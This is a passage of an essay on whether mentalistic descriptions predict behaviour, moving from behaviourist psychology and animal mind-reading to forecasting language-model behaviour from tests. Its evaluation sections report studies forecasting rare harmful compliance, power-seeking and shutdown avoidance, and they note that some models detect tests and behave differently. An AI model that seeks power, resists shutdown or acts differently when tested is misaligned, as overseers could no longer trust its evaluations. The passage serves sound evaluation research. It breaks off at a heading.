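Real measurements are noisy, so treatments never match perfectly. A model with nine separate links will also always fit past data at least as well as one with six. Elliott Sober's *Black box inference* (1998) proposes an empirical procedure for testing a model with an intervening variable against a model without one. For example, if all the effects are proportional, the direct model has nine adjustable strengths. In the thirst model, the effect of cause *i* on measure *j* is a product, *aᵢ* × *bⱼ*, which takes six numbers. Only five are free, because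 doubling every *a* and halving every *b* leaves every product the same.

Akaike's criterion, which Malcolm Forster and Sober defended in 1994, is one standard way to allow for the difference. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts one point for each adjustable number. The direct model has four more adjustable numbers, so it scores higher only if it fits better by more than four points. A lead of 10 would be enough, but a lead of 1.5 would leave the thirst model with the higher score. The score estimates how well each model would predict more data of the same kind, so the model with the higher score may not predict better in new conditions.

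Hempel's dilemma remains, however. A behaviourist can adopt the rule that treatments which match on one measure match on all of them, and then make every forecast that Miller makes. The rule doesn't mention thirst, although someone who thought only in terms of separate links would have had little reason to expect it. A successful test also wouldn't show that the single variable is mental.

### A summary or a hidden cause

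MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained that their fellow psychologists used one name for two different kinds of unobserved variable. They proposed to call a summary of observations an "intervening variable" and a hidden cause a "hypothetical construct", and illustrated the difference with electrical resistance and the electron. To say that a wire has a resistance of 10 ohms is to say that 20 volts will drive a current of 2 amps through it, and so on for other voltages, so resistance summarises the readings. An electron is supposed to be a thing, and claims about electrons could be false even if every meter reading came out as predicted.

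By this standard, Hull's habit strength is a summary. In his full equation it is the product of four terms, which depend on the number of rewards, their size, their delay, and the timing of stimulus and response. One could group the same terms differently and name those products instead, and MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent ways of doing so. Someone who accepts Hull's equations can't sensibly deny that habit strength exists, because saying it exists means only that the equations are correct. By contrast, the small anticipatory responses in Hull's and Spence's later theories are supposed to be events in the animal's body, so an experimenter could look for them and fail to find them.

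Even a term that only summarises observations can support a risky prediction if there are several ways to measure what it refers to. The strength of an electric current determines both how much silver it deposits and how far it moves a needle, and no definition guarantees that the two measurements will agree. Hull similarly derived the delay before a response, its probability and its persistence after rewards stop from one quantity, which implies that on average the three should be perfectly correlated. MacCorquodale and Meehl leave open whether they are.

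Someone who posits a hidden cause can do more, such as predict the effect of changing that cause directly. But the cause then has to be compatible with what other sciences have found. MacCorquodale and Meehl's cautionary example is Freud's libido, which began as a general name for sexual needs but was soon described as a fluid that could flow, be dammed up and return to earlier channels. The nervous system has no pipes to carry such a fluid. A researcher can make the same mistake with "sycophantic" by first using it to name a model's rate of agreement and later using it to explain that rate.

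Personality testing shows why people infer unobserved states despite the risk. The MMPI, a long questionnaire, was originally used to distinguish psychiatric patients from other people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how later research tried to work out what sort of person produces each pattern of scores. With such a description, a clinician can predict behaviour that nobody has tested the questionnaire against, but someone still has to check whether the prediction is accurate.

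### Beliefs that predict only in combination

A thirstier rat generally drinks more, but no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone, as Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued in 1957. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and doesn't believe the umbrella is broken. Hilary Putnam (1963) made a related point about pain by imagining "super-spartans", who feel it as keenly as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or complain.

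Tolman and his colleagues had met this problem when they defined what it means for a rat to expect food at a certain place. Under their definition, which Hempel quotes, a rat with this expectation will take the path that points straight to the place if it has gone without food and finds its usual path blocked. They had to include the lack of food because a rat that has just eaten may know where the food is but not go to it, so their definition of a belief assumes a desire for food.

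This objection is most damaging to behaviourists who hoped to translate each mental term into a list of stimuli and responses, since every entry on the list would need another mental term. But it does not affect behaviourists who predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

A belief can't predict behaviour on its own. It has to be combined with desires, and if the forecast fails, the forecaster can always blame the desires. Suppose people take an umbrella when the chance of rain, multiplied by how much they mind getting wet, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it. Ann puts the chance of rain at 30% and minds getting wet 9 units. Bob puts it at 90% and minds 3 units. Both products are 2.7, so Ann and Bob make the same choice about every umbrella, however heavy, and nobody could tell their beliefs apart by watching those choices. Offering them a ticket that pays $10 if it rains would reveal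 the difference. If both care only about money, Ann will pay up to $3 for it and Bob up to $9.

A forecaster can identify a belief by varying what is at stake, or by limiting beforehand how beliefs can lead to actions, as Smolin and Wilder do with language models. The forecaster must then attribute the same desires when predicting the next case.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett fills in the missing beliefs and desires by assuming that the system is rational. Someone taking the intentional stance towards a system works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Anyone who knows chess can predict that a chess program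 will take an undefended queen, though hardly anyone could predict the move by tracing currents through a chip.

The intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's own cases in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. They also discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. This part only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

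In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett uses the Game of Life to explain what such short descriptions capture. Each cell on a grid is on or off, and a simple rule about its eight neighbours determines its next state. A five-cell arrangement called a glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Computing where it will be after 400 steps on a 200-by-200 grid, cell by cell, takes 16 million applications of the rule. One can instead predict that it will have moved 100 cells diagonally, which is right unless it hits something. Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind. They are real because people who use them predict well with far less effort, even though their predictions are sometimes wrong. He also allows that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

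This gives Hempel a further reply to the dilemma, since a replacement theory that nobody could ever use doesn't help a forecaster. It supports mental terms in particular less strongly, because a failure rate is also a shortcut, as is a regression on the source and wording of a claim. The intentional stance has to be compared with those shortcuts, since predicting better than a calculation that nobody would attempt shows little.

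### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine meant to show that good conversation isn't enough for intelligence. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because whatever intelligence went into the replies was the programmers'.

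Nobody could build Block's machine. Even with only two sensible choices for each word, it would have to store about 10³⁰¹ conversations of 1,000 words, and the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is possible and unintelligent, then a disposition to give sensible answers isn't enough to make something intelligent, and how something produces its answers matters too. A supporter of the shallow theories of belief described earlier could refuse to call the machine unintelligent, though few people are comfortable with that.

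Block's example has little bearing on whether mentalistic descriptions predict well. If the programmers gave the machine the answers of a well-informed aunt, someone who treated it as believing what such an aunt believes would predict its replies very well, including replies to questions that nobody had typed before. The mentalistic description would then predict the behaviour of a machine that, if Block is right, has no intelligence at all.

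The machine would fail when the hour ran out, because it would have nothing left to print while the aunt would carry on talking. Someone who had looked inside could have predicted this, but no transcript of a shorter conversation would have revealed it. Language models aren't tables of this kind, since a few billion weights can't hold more than a minuscule share of the conversations the models can continue. But a description could still fit all the tests and fail outside them because of how the system works.

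### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

Psychologists have argued for decades about a version of this problem in which a chimpanzee makes the predictions. Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a chimpanzee films of a person struggling with problems, such as bananas out of reach, to find out whether she would attribute a purpose to him. They introduced the phrase "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states. They call it a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because it can be used to predict behaviour.

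Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello later had chimpanzees compete for food. A subordinate animal watched an experimenter hide food in one of two cups, and sometimes a dominant animal could watch too. The subordinate was less likely to go for the food if the dominant had seen it hidden. When a different dominant, who hadn't watched, took the first one's place, the subordinate became bolder again. The subordinates seemed to keep track of which dominants knew where the food was.

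Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, answer that a rule about behaviour would produce the same results: don't go for the food if that particular dominant was present and facing it when it was hidden. They argue that a chimpanzee that infers that a rival has seen something must base this on something visible, such as which way the rival was facing. It must therefore already have a category for that behaviour, and the category would be enough to guide its choice. More control conditions don't help, because each gives the animal another visible cue and so permits another rule. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, found that subordinates in their own version of the food competition got more of the hidden food than of the food the dominant could see. The dispute is mainly about how to interpret such results.

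Andrew Whiten defended mind-reading with an argument like Miller's. Many cues can show that a rival knows where the food is, and the rival's knowledge matters for many decisions. An animal that groups the cues into one state and acts on that state needs far fewer links than one with a separate rule for every pair of cue and decision. Sober applied his test to this question too. But Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables. For Andrews (2005), the issue is whether any of the categories chimpanzees use are psychological. Counting links can show that an animal groups the cues together, but not whether it groups them as "he was facing it" or "he saw it", because both would save the same number of links.

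Povinelli and Vonk suggest a test in which a chimpanzee has no familiar behaviour to go by. She first plays with a red bucket and a blue one. When she puts them over her head, the red one leaves her in total darkness and the blue one lets her see. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time, one person in each, and can beg for food from either. If she attributes seeing to others, she should beg from the person wearing the blue bucket. If she has only rules about how others behave, she has no basis for choosing between them.

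Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind on great apes. Some apes learned that a barrier was opaque, while others learned that a barrier that looked the same from a distance was see-through up close. All of them then watched films in which a man went behind the barrier while another character moved the object he wanted. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked towards the object's old location, as if they expected him to search there. A rule such as "others behind that barrier will act as I would have acted behind it" could still account for this, but using it comes close to attributing a point of view to others.

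Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, examines the sceptics' claim that the evidence gives mind-reading no support if someone can explain it another way. That standard seems too strict to me, because someone can always write a rule to fit a finished experiment. The rule deserves equal credit only if its author would have used it to predict the result beforehand. Povinelli and Vonk deserve credit for describing an experiment in which the two accounts predict different results.

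### Agents and devices

One can also ask how probable each kind of description is, given the behaviour. Palminteri and Wu recommend this for consciousness in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, arguing that we should attribute it to a machine if doing so helps to explain and predict what the machine does. They use Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a hidden state, given the behaviour, is proportional to the state's prior probability times the probability of the behaviour if the state is present. Even if that second probability is high, the behaviour is no evidence for the state if it is just as probable without it, so the calculation must also include a rival explanation that leaves the state out.

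Orseau and colleagues supply one. They call a description of a system as a mapping from inputs to outputs a "device", and a description of it as pursuing a goal an "agent". If both start out equally probable, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent description, averaged over all the goals considered, and M_device is the corresponding average over the possible input-output rules. Suppose something makes ten moves, and the agent description gives each a probability of 0.9 while the device description gives each 0.5. Then M_agent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and M_device is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the probability that it is an agent is about 99.7%. Each factor is the probability of the next move given the earlier ones, so the formula measures how well a description predicts behaviour, not just how well it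 explains it afterwards.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. Described as a device, it responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which together make 24 possible situations. In a situation the triangle has not been in before, the device description gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has gone left there once, the probability of left rises to 2/5 the next time, and after two lefts it rises to 1/2. The table gives the negative logarithm of M for each description, so lower numbers are better.

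| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the exact difference is 6.85, which makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The formula only compares the available descriptions, so it gives the random walk a 92% probability of being a device even though neither description predicts the walk at all well.

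In another run the triangle changed its goal partway. The device description scored 64.5, and an agent description with one fixed goal scored 92.1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent description's score fell to 30.3. Adjustments like this can make a mentalistic description fit anything, but they set the probability of a change in advance, and the agent description loses some probability for every change it needs.

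The result also depends on which rules count as devices. If a device may be any computer program, one such program works out the shortest route to the blue balloon and takes it. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the agent behaves. This is a mathematical form of Povinelli and Vonk's objection that unrestricted rules can mimic any goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. What counts as an agent would then depend partly on how much computing the observer can do.

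Each description is scored on the run it was fitted to, in a grid that never changes. Moving the blue balloon halfway through the run would be a harder test. If the triangle is trying to reach the balloon, it should change course when the balloon moves. If it only reacts to walls, it should carry on as before until the balloon appears in front of it.

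## How far input-output testing predicts

Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that most deep-learning research makes the behaviourist assumption that researchers can understand a model's abilities, limits and risks from its behaviour alone. They hope that studying the insides of neural networks will do for AI what the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s did for psychology, when psychologists turned from stimuli and responses to mental representations.

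The comparison with behaviourism is partly fair. A company that releases a model after trying it on a few thousand prompts is doing without inner states, as Skinner thought psychologists could. But Hull and Skinner also had theories of how animals learn, which experiments could contradict, and input-output testing includes no such theory. A tester who finds that a model gives way to users 78% of the time hasn't explained how it came to do so, and can still think the model has beliefs. Tolman and Adams argued from inputs and outputs alone that rats have expectations.

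Many people who analyse tests also infer things they can't observe. Item response theory, used in educational testing, assigns each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on both. Researchers have applied this and similar methods to language models. Davies and Khakzar call the study of behaviour and of internals complementary. Their criticism is strongest as the claim that a record of inputs and outputs leaves out something needed for prediction. Whether it does depends on how far the new prompts differ from the tested ones.

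### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a tester runs *n* prompts and the model fails on none of them. If it fails on each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the failure rate were any higher, the tester would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures.

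The calculation needs no theory of the model and works equally well for a batch of light bulbs. But a 0.3% bound on the failure rate is weak reassurance for a model that answers a million prompts a day, because it allows up to 3,000 failures a day. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, yet would fail about 100 times a day in use. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million tests without a failure.

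The trials must also be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are rewordings of ten questions, they may provide little more information than ten trials, for which the bound is 26%.

The bound assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts people will send, and this assumption usually fails in deployment. Suppose the tester left out very long conversations, which make up 1% of real prompts, and the model fails on all of them. Its true failure rate is then at least 1%, more than three times the bound. Another 10,000 tests of the old kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number.

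### Forecasting the worst of a million prompts

A tester can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely the model is to fail on each one. A test usually records one answer per prompt, but a model may refuse the same dangerous request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by running the prompt many times. If the behaviour is one particular answer, they calculate it from the probabilities the model gives for each successive word.

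They then convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. For the ten highest scores, they plot the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to shares too small to observe in the test, such as one prompt in a million.

If the probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, the line implies that *k* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and *k* falls from 4 to 3 between them. The forecaster multiplies *k* by three quarters again for each later row.

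| Share of prompts at or above this level | Elicitation probability | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 2.25 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 1.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% | 1.27 |

The straight line has some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. One of these, called Gumbel, gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern and check how well it forecasts.

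The researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions before fine-tuning. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very poor. A rival method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they make a model look safer than it is. The rival method's poor results suggest that typical prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones.

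Low probabilities also add up. If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues applied the method to behaviour that people often describe in mental terms, such as seeking power or trying to avoid shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and forecast how likely the model would be to make the unwanted choice under the worst prompt. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and forecasts from the bell curve were off by 12. When no tested prompt had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points. Jones and colleagues used only output probabilities and didn't have to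 decide whether the model wanted power.

Like the 3/*n* bound, all these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew on the same supply of machine-written prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the method underestimated the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The paper also proves that the forecast can be far too low whenever deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line through the ten highest scores then describes the wrong prompts. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared error on fresh inputs by factors of 14 to 60 in a small game with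 rare traps and in a model built to be vulnerable to misuse.

Another method reduces the number of runs needed for each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change, and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 runs would usually produce no harmful answer. Because the method steers activations, it goes beyond input-output testing, though it adds no mental terms.

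### Rating what a question demands

A model's average score doesn't help forecast which questions it will get right, because it leads to the same forecast for every question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make better forecasts by first describing the questions.

They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, most running from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and working out what other people believe. Two others measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. On a sample of these, its ratings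 were close to those that five people agreed on.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. To find it, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, plot the share of right answers at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the plotted questions right. If a tester repeated the hardest questions many times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the curve would still cross 50% at 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, adds that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one.

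The 18 abilities together make up the model's ability profile. If there were only four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail on a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale. In practice, Zhou and colleagues get better forecasts by training a separate classifier for each model. The classifier receives the question's 18 demand ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess, but not the ability profile, and learns from the model's past results which combinations lead to failure.

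They compared this classifier with two that learned from the same results but used the text of the questions as input. One was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the other used an average of numerical codes for the words. The table shows the average AUC across 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word codes |
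|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new tests | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on a question's text were as accurate as predictions based on ratings of its demands. Under new conditions, the predictions based on ratings were more accurate, though they got worse too. On new tests, their AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their 20 tests cover some combinations of demands poorly and contain too few questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong.

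These results support describing questions in general terms, but they less clearly support mentalistic description. Many of the scales have psychological names, yet they describe what a question requires rather than what the model believes or wants. Unusualness, length and ease of guessing aren't psychological at all. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, an ability is closer to electrical resistance than to the electron, because it is defined as the point where a curve crosses 50% and so summarises results without naming a cause.

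The ratings and the Llama classifier also drew on unequal background knowledge. The ratings reflect what the people who wrote the scales know about difficult questions, plus whatever GPT-4o added when it applied them. The Llama classifier had to learn from the text and the results. A closer comparison would test whether forecasts for new tests got worse when GPT-4o used scales without psychological terms, such as the number of steps in a solution or the rarity of the facts it needs.

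### Predicting from the training task

A forecaster can also predict a model's behaviour from what developers trained it to do, without using mental terms or activations. This is closer to behaviourism than ordinary testing is, because it explains present behaviour by the model's history. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares it to predicting that a bird that buries thousands of seeds will remember places well.

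Since language models learn mainly by predicting text from the internet, McCoy and colleagues inferred that they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. When only one answer fits, the second factor shouldn't matter, but it can because the model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. Suppose the right answer is an odd sentence with an estimated fit of 0.9, and a wrong answer is an ordinary sentence with an estimated fit of 0.1. If the ordinary sentence is 20 times as common, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model favours the wrong answer.

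McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding a message means moving each letter back, whatever the message says. When the shift was 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely one. The likely sentences came from news articles. To make the unlikely ones, the researchers replaced some words with surprising ones of the same length and shuffled the order. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words, so trouble with individual letters doesn't explain the difference. In another task, reversing a list of words, its accuracy dropped from 97% to 53% when the answer was unlikely.

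Language models should also do better on tasks that are common in their training text than on rare ones of equal difficulty. People on internet forums use the 13-place cipher to hide spoilers, so it appears online about 60 times as often as the 2-place version. GPT-4 was much better at the 13-place version. When given a 12-place cipher message that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is wrong but in good English, as one would expect from a bias towards likely text.

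A mentalistic description does worse here, at least in its obvious form. Someone who sees a person decode a 13-place cipher will conclude that she knows the method and can manage 12 places too. The same conclusion about GPT-4 would have been wrong. A defender could say that GPT-4 only half knows the method and guesses the rest, much as people do with bad handwriting. That would explain the fluent mistakes, but predicting that 13 places would be easier than 2 would also have required knowing what was in the training text.

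The training task leads only to forecasts that one thing will be harder than another. McCoy and colleagues say they aren't claiming that models can't do the harder tasks, and the figures of 51% and 13% don't follow from their argument. Nor did the argument give a firm forecast for models trained differently. OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding it for solving problems through long reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues saw two possibilities beforehand: likelihood might matter less because of the new training, or its effects might persist because o1 had probably also learned to predict words.

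An early version of o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, about as well as from the first letters. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks got harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote more hidden reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

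*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. R1 decoded a message correctly but kept doubting the answer because it made no sense in English. On an encoding task, it reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final answer. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, o1 and R1, so the direction of these effects is more useful for forecasting than the percentages.

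When researchers control the training, they can predict more than a direction. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies how models pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A model can treat the examples as one of the tasks it met in training, or apply a more general solution that also works for new tasks. The paper predicts a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on the training data, the training objective and limits on computation. These predictions, made without using the models' weights, matched their behaviour almost perfectly throughout training. Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial chatbot knows its training data well enough to do the same.

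### When extrapolation from tests fails

Input-output testing fails most clearly on kinds of prompts that weren't tested, and sampling test prompts from past use doesn't always prevent this. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model change their requests according to how it responds. Future prompts may therefore not resemble past ones. Users also find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do.

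Test results apply to one version of a model in one setting. McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was much better at reversing word lists in the chat interface than through the API, where they had run their experiments. Developers often change a model's system prompt after testing it, and may connect it to tools that the tests didn't include. Even when everything else stays the same, small changes to a prompt's wording can lower accuracy, and some models can detect a test and behave differently during it.

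Extrapolation can also fail because the tester scored something other than the behaviour that matters. If the training text contained the test questions, a high score may mean only that the model memorised the answers. Zhou and colleagues rate how unusual each question is, partly to detect such memorisation. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact answer, although the same information can be worded in many ways. They also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about power might not match what it does when it can write freely.

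A tester can measure beforehand how much accuracy the forecasts lose on some kinds of prompt by withholding all prompts of those kinds, as Zhou and colleagues did with entire tests. But the tester can only withhold prompts that someone has already thought to collect.

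## Beliefs inferred from answers

Zhou and colleagues forecast a model's answers by rating the questions. A forecaster can also work out what the model would have to believe to give its earlier answers, and use that belief to predict its next ones. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs exactly when such predictions succeed. In a passage that Smolin and Wilder quote from *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman add that the forecaster must assume the system is rational.

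Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply interpretationism to the characters of a simulated town called Smallville. Each character is a program that records what it observes in a file and uses a language model to plan its day. One of them had the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what they would like to do there. These conversations have little in common except the party, so an observer who attributes the goal to the character can predict what it will bring up with the next resident. (An observer who opened the file could predict this too, because the file stated the goal in plain English.)

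The main objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. If we suppose that a thermometer believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report the temperature, we can predict its reading perfectly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give Dennett's reply that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The expansion of mercury explains the reading at least as well, so the thermometer has no beliefs. Other interpretationists could add further conditions, perhaps ones that exclude Block's lookup table.

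If Dennett is right, accurate prediction isn't enough to show that a language model has beliefs, and an interpretationist has to compare mentalistic descriptions with rival ones, just as someone who only wants good forecasts does.

### Sixteen questions about one unknown fact

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In each case, the model must judge one yes-or-no fact from incomplete evidence. In the kidney-disease cases, the evidence is a short profile of the patient, with details such as age, diabetes and smoking. The Werewolf cases come from a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The model sees what one villager has seen so far and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the social science cases, the model reads the materials of a survey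 experiment and judges whether condition A produced a higher average outcome than condition B.

The sixteen questions about each case take six forms.

| Form of question | Number | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Probability from a list | 2 | "Somewhat likely", or a range such as 13% to 30% |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
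| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. Someone who puts the chance of illness at *z* and accepts a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 expects to gain *rz* − (1 − *z*) points. This is positive when *z* is above 1/(*r* + 1), so a bet that wins 4 points is worth taking above 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs. Smolin and Wilder used wins of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

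Suppose a model recommends screening a patient at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33.3%. Its degree of belief that the patient is ill is then probably between 10% and 20%. A forecaster who has seen only those four answers can predict that the model will take the bet that wins 9 points, refuse the one that wins 4, and give a probability of around 15% when asked.

### From a belief to a choice

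Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Smolin and Wilder predict the chance of each answer. For decisions with a known threshold τ, they use

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *z* is the degree of belief. The slope β determines how sharply the answer changes from no to yes as *z* passes the threshold, and α allows for a general lean towards yes or no.

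This example uses an α of 0 and a β of 2, both only for illustration, and a threshold of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A belief of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, four times the threshold's odds. Multiplying the logarithm of this ratio by 2 squares the ratio, so the odds of a yes are 4² = 16 to 1, a chance of 94%. A belief of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, which is 4/9 of the threshold's odds. Squaring 4/9 gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, a chance of 16%. With a steeper slope (a larger β), the model behaves more like someone who applies the threshold exactly.

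| Degree of belief | Chance of yes if β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 16% | 1.7% |

In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder leave out τ and fit a separate α and β for every question, which allows a model to switch at a threshold other than the one in the prompt. They require only that β be positive. They tie *z* to the probability scale by assuming that the number a model states equals *z* on average. For each model and domain, they fit the equations on about four fifths of the cases and forecast the rest.

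### How well the belief predicted

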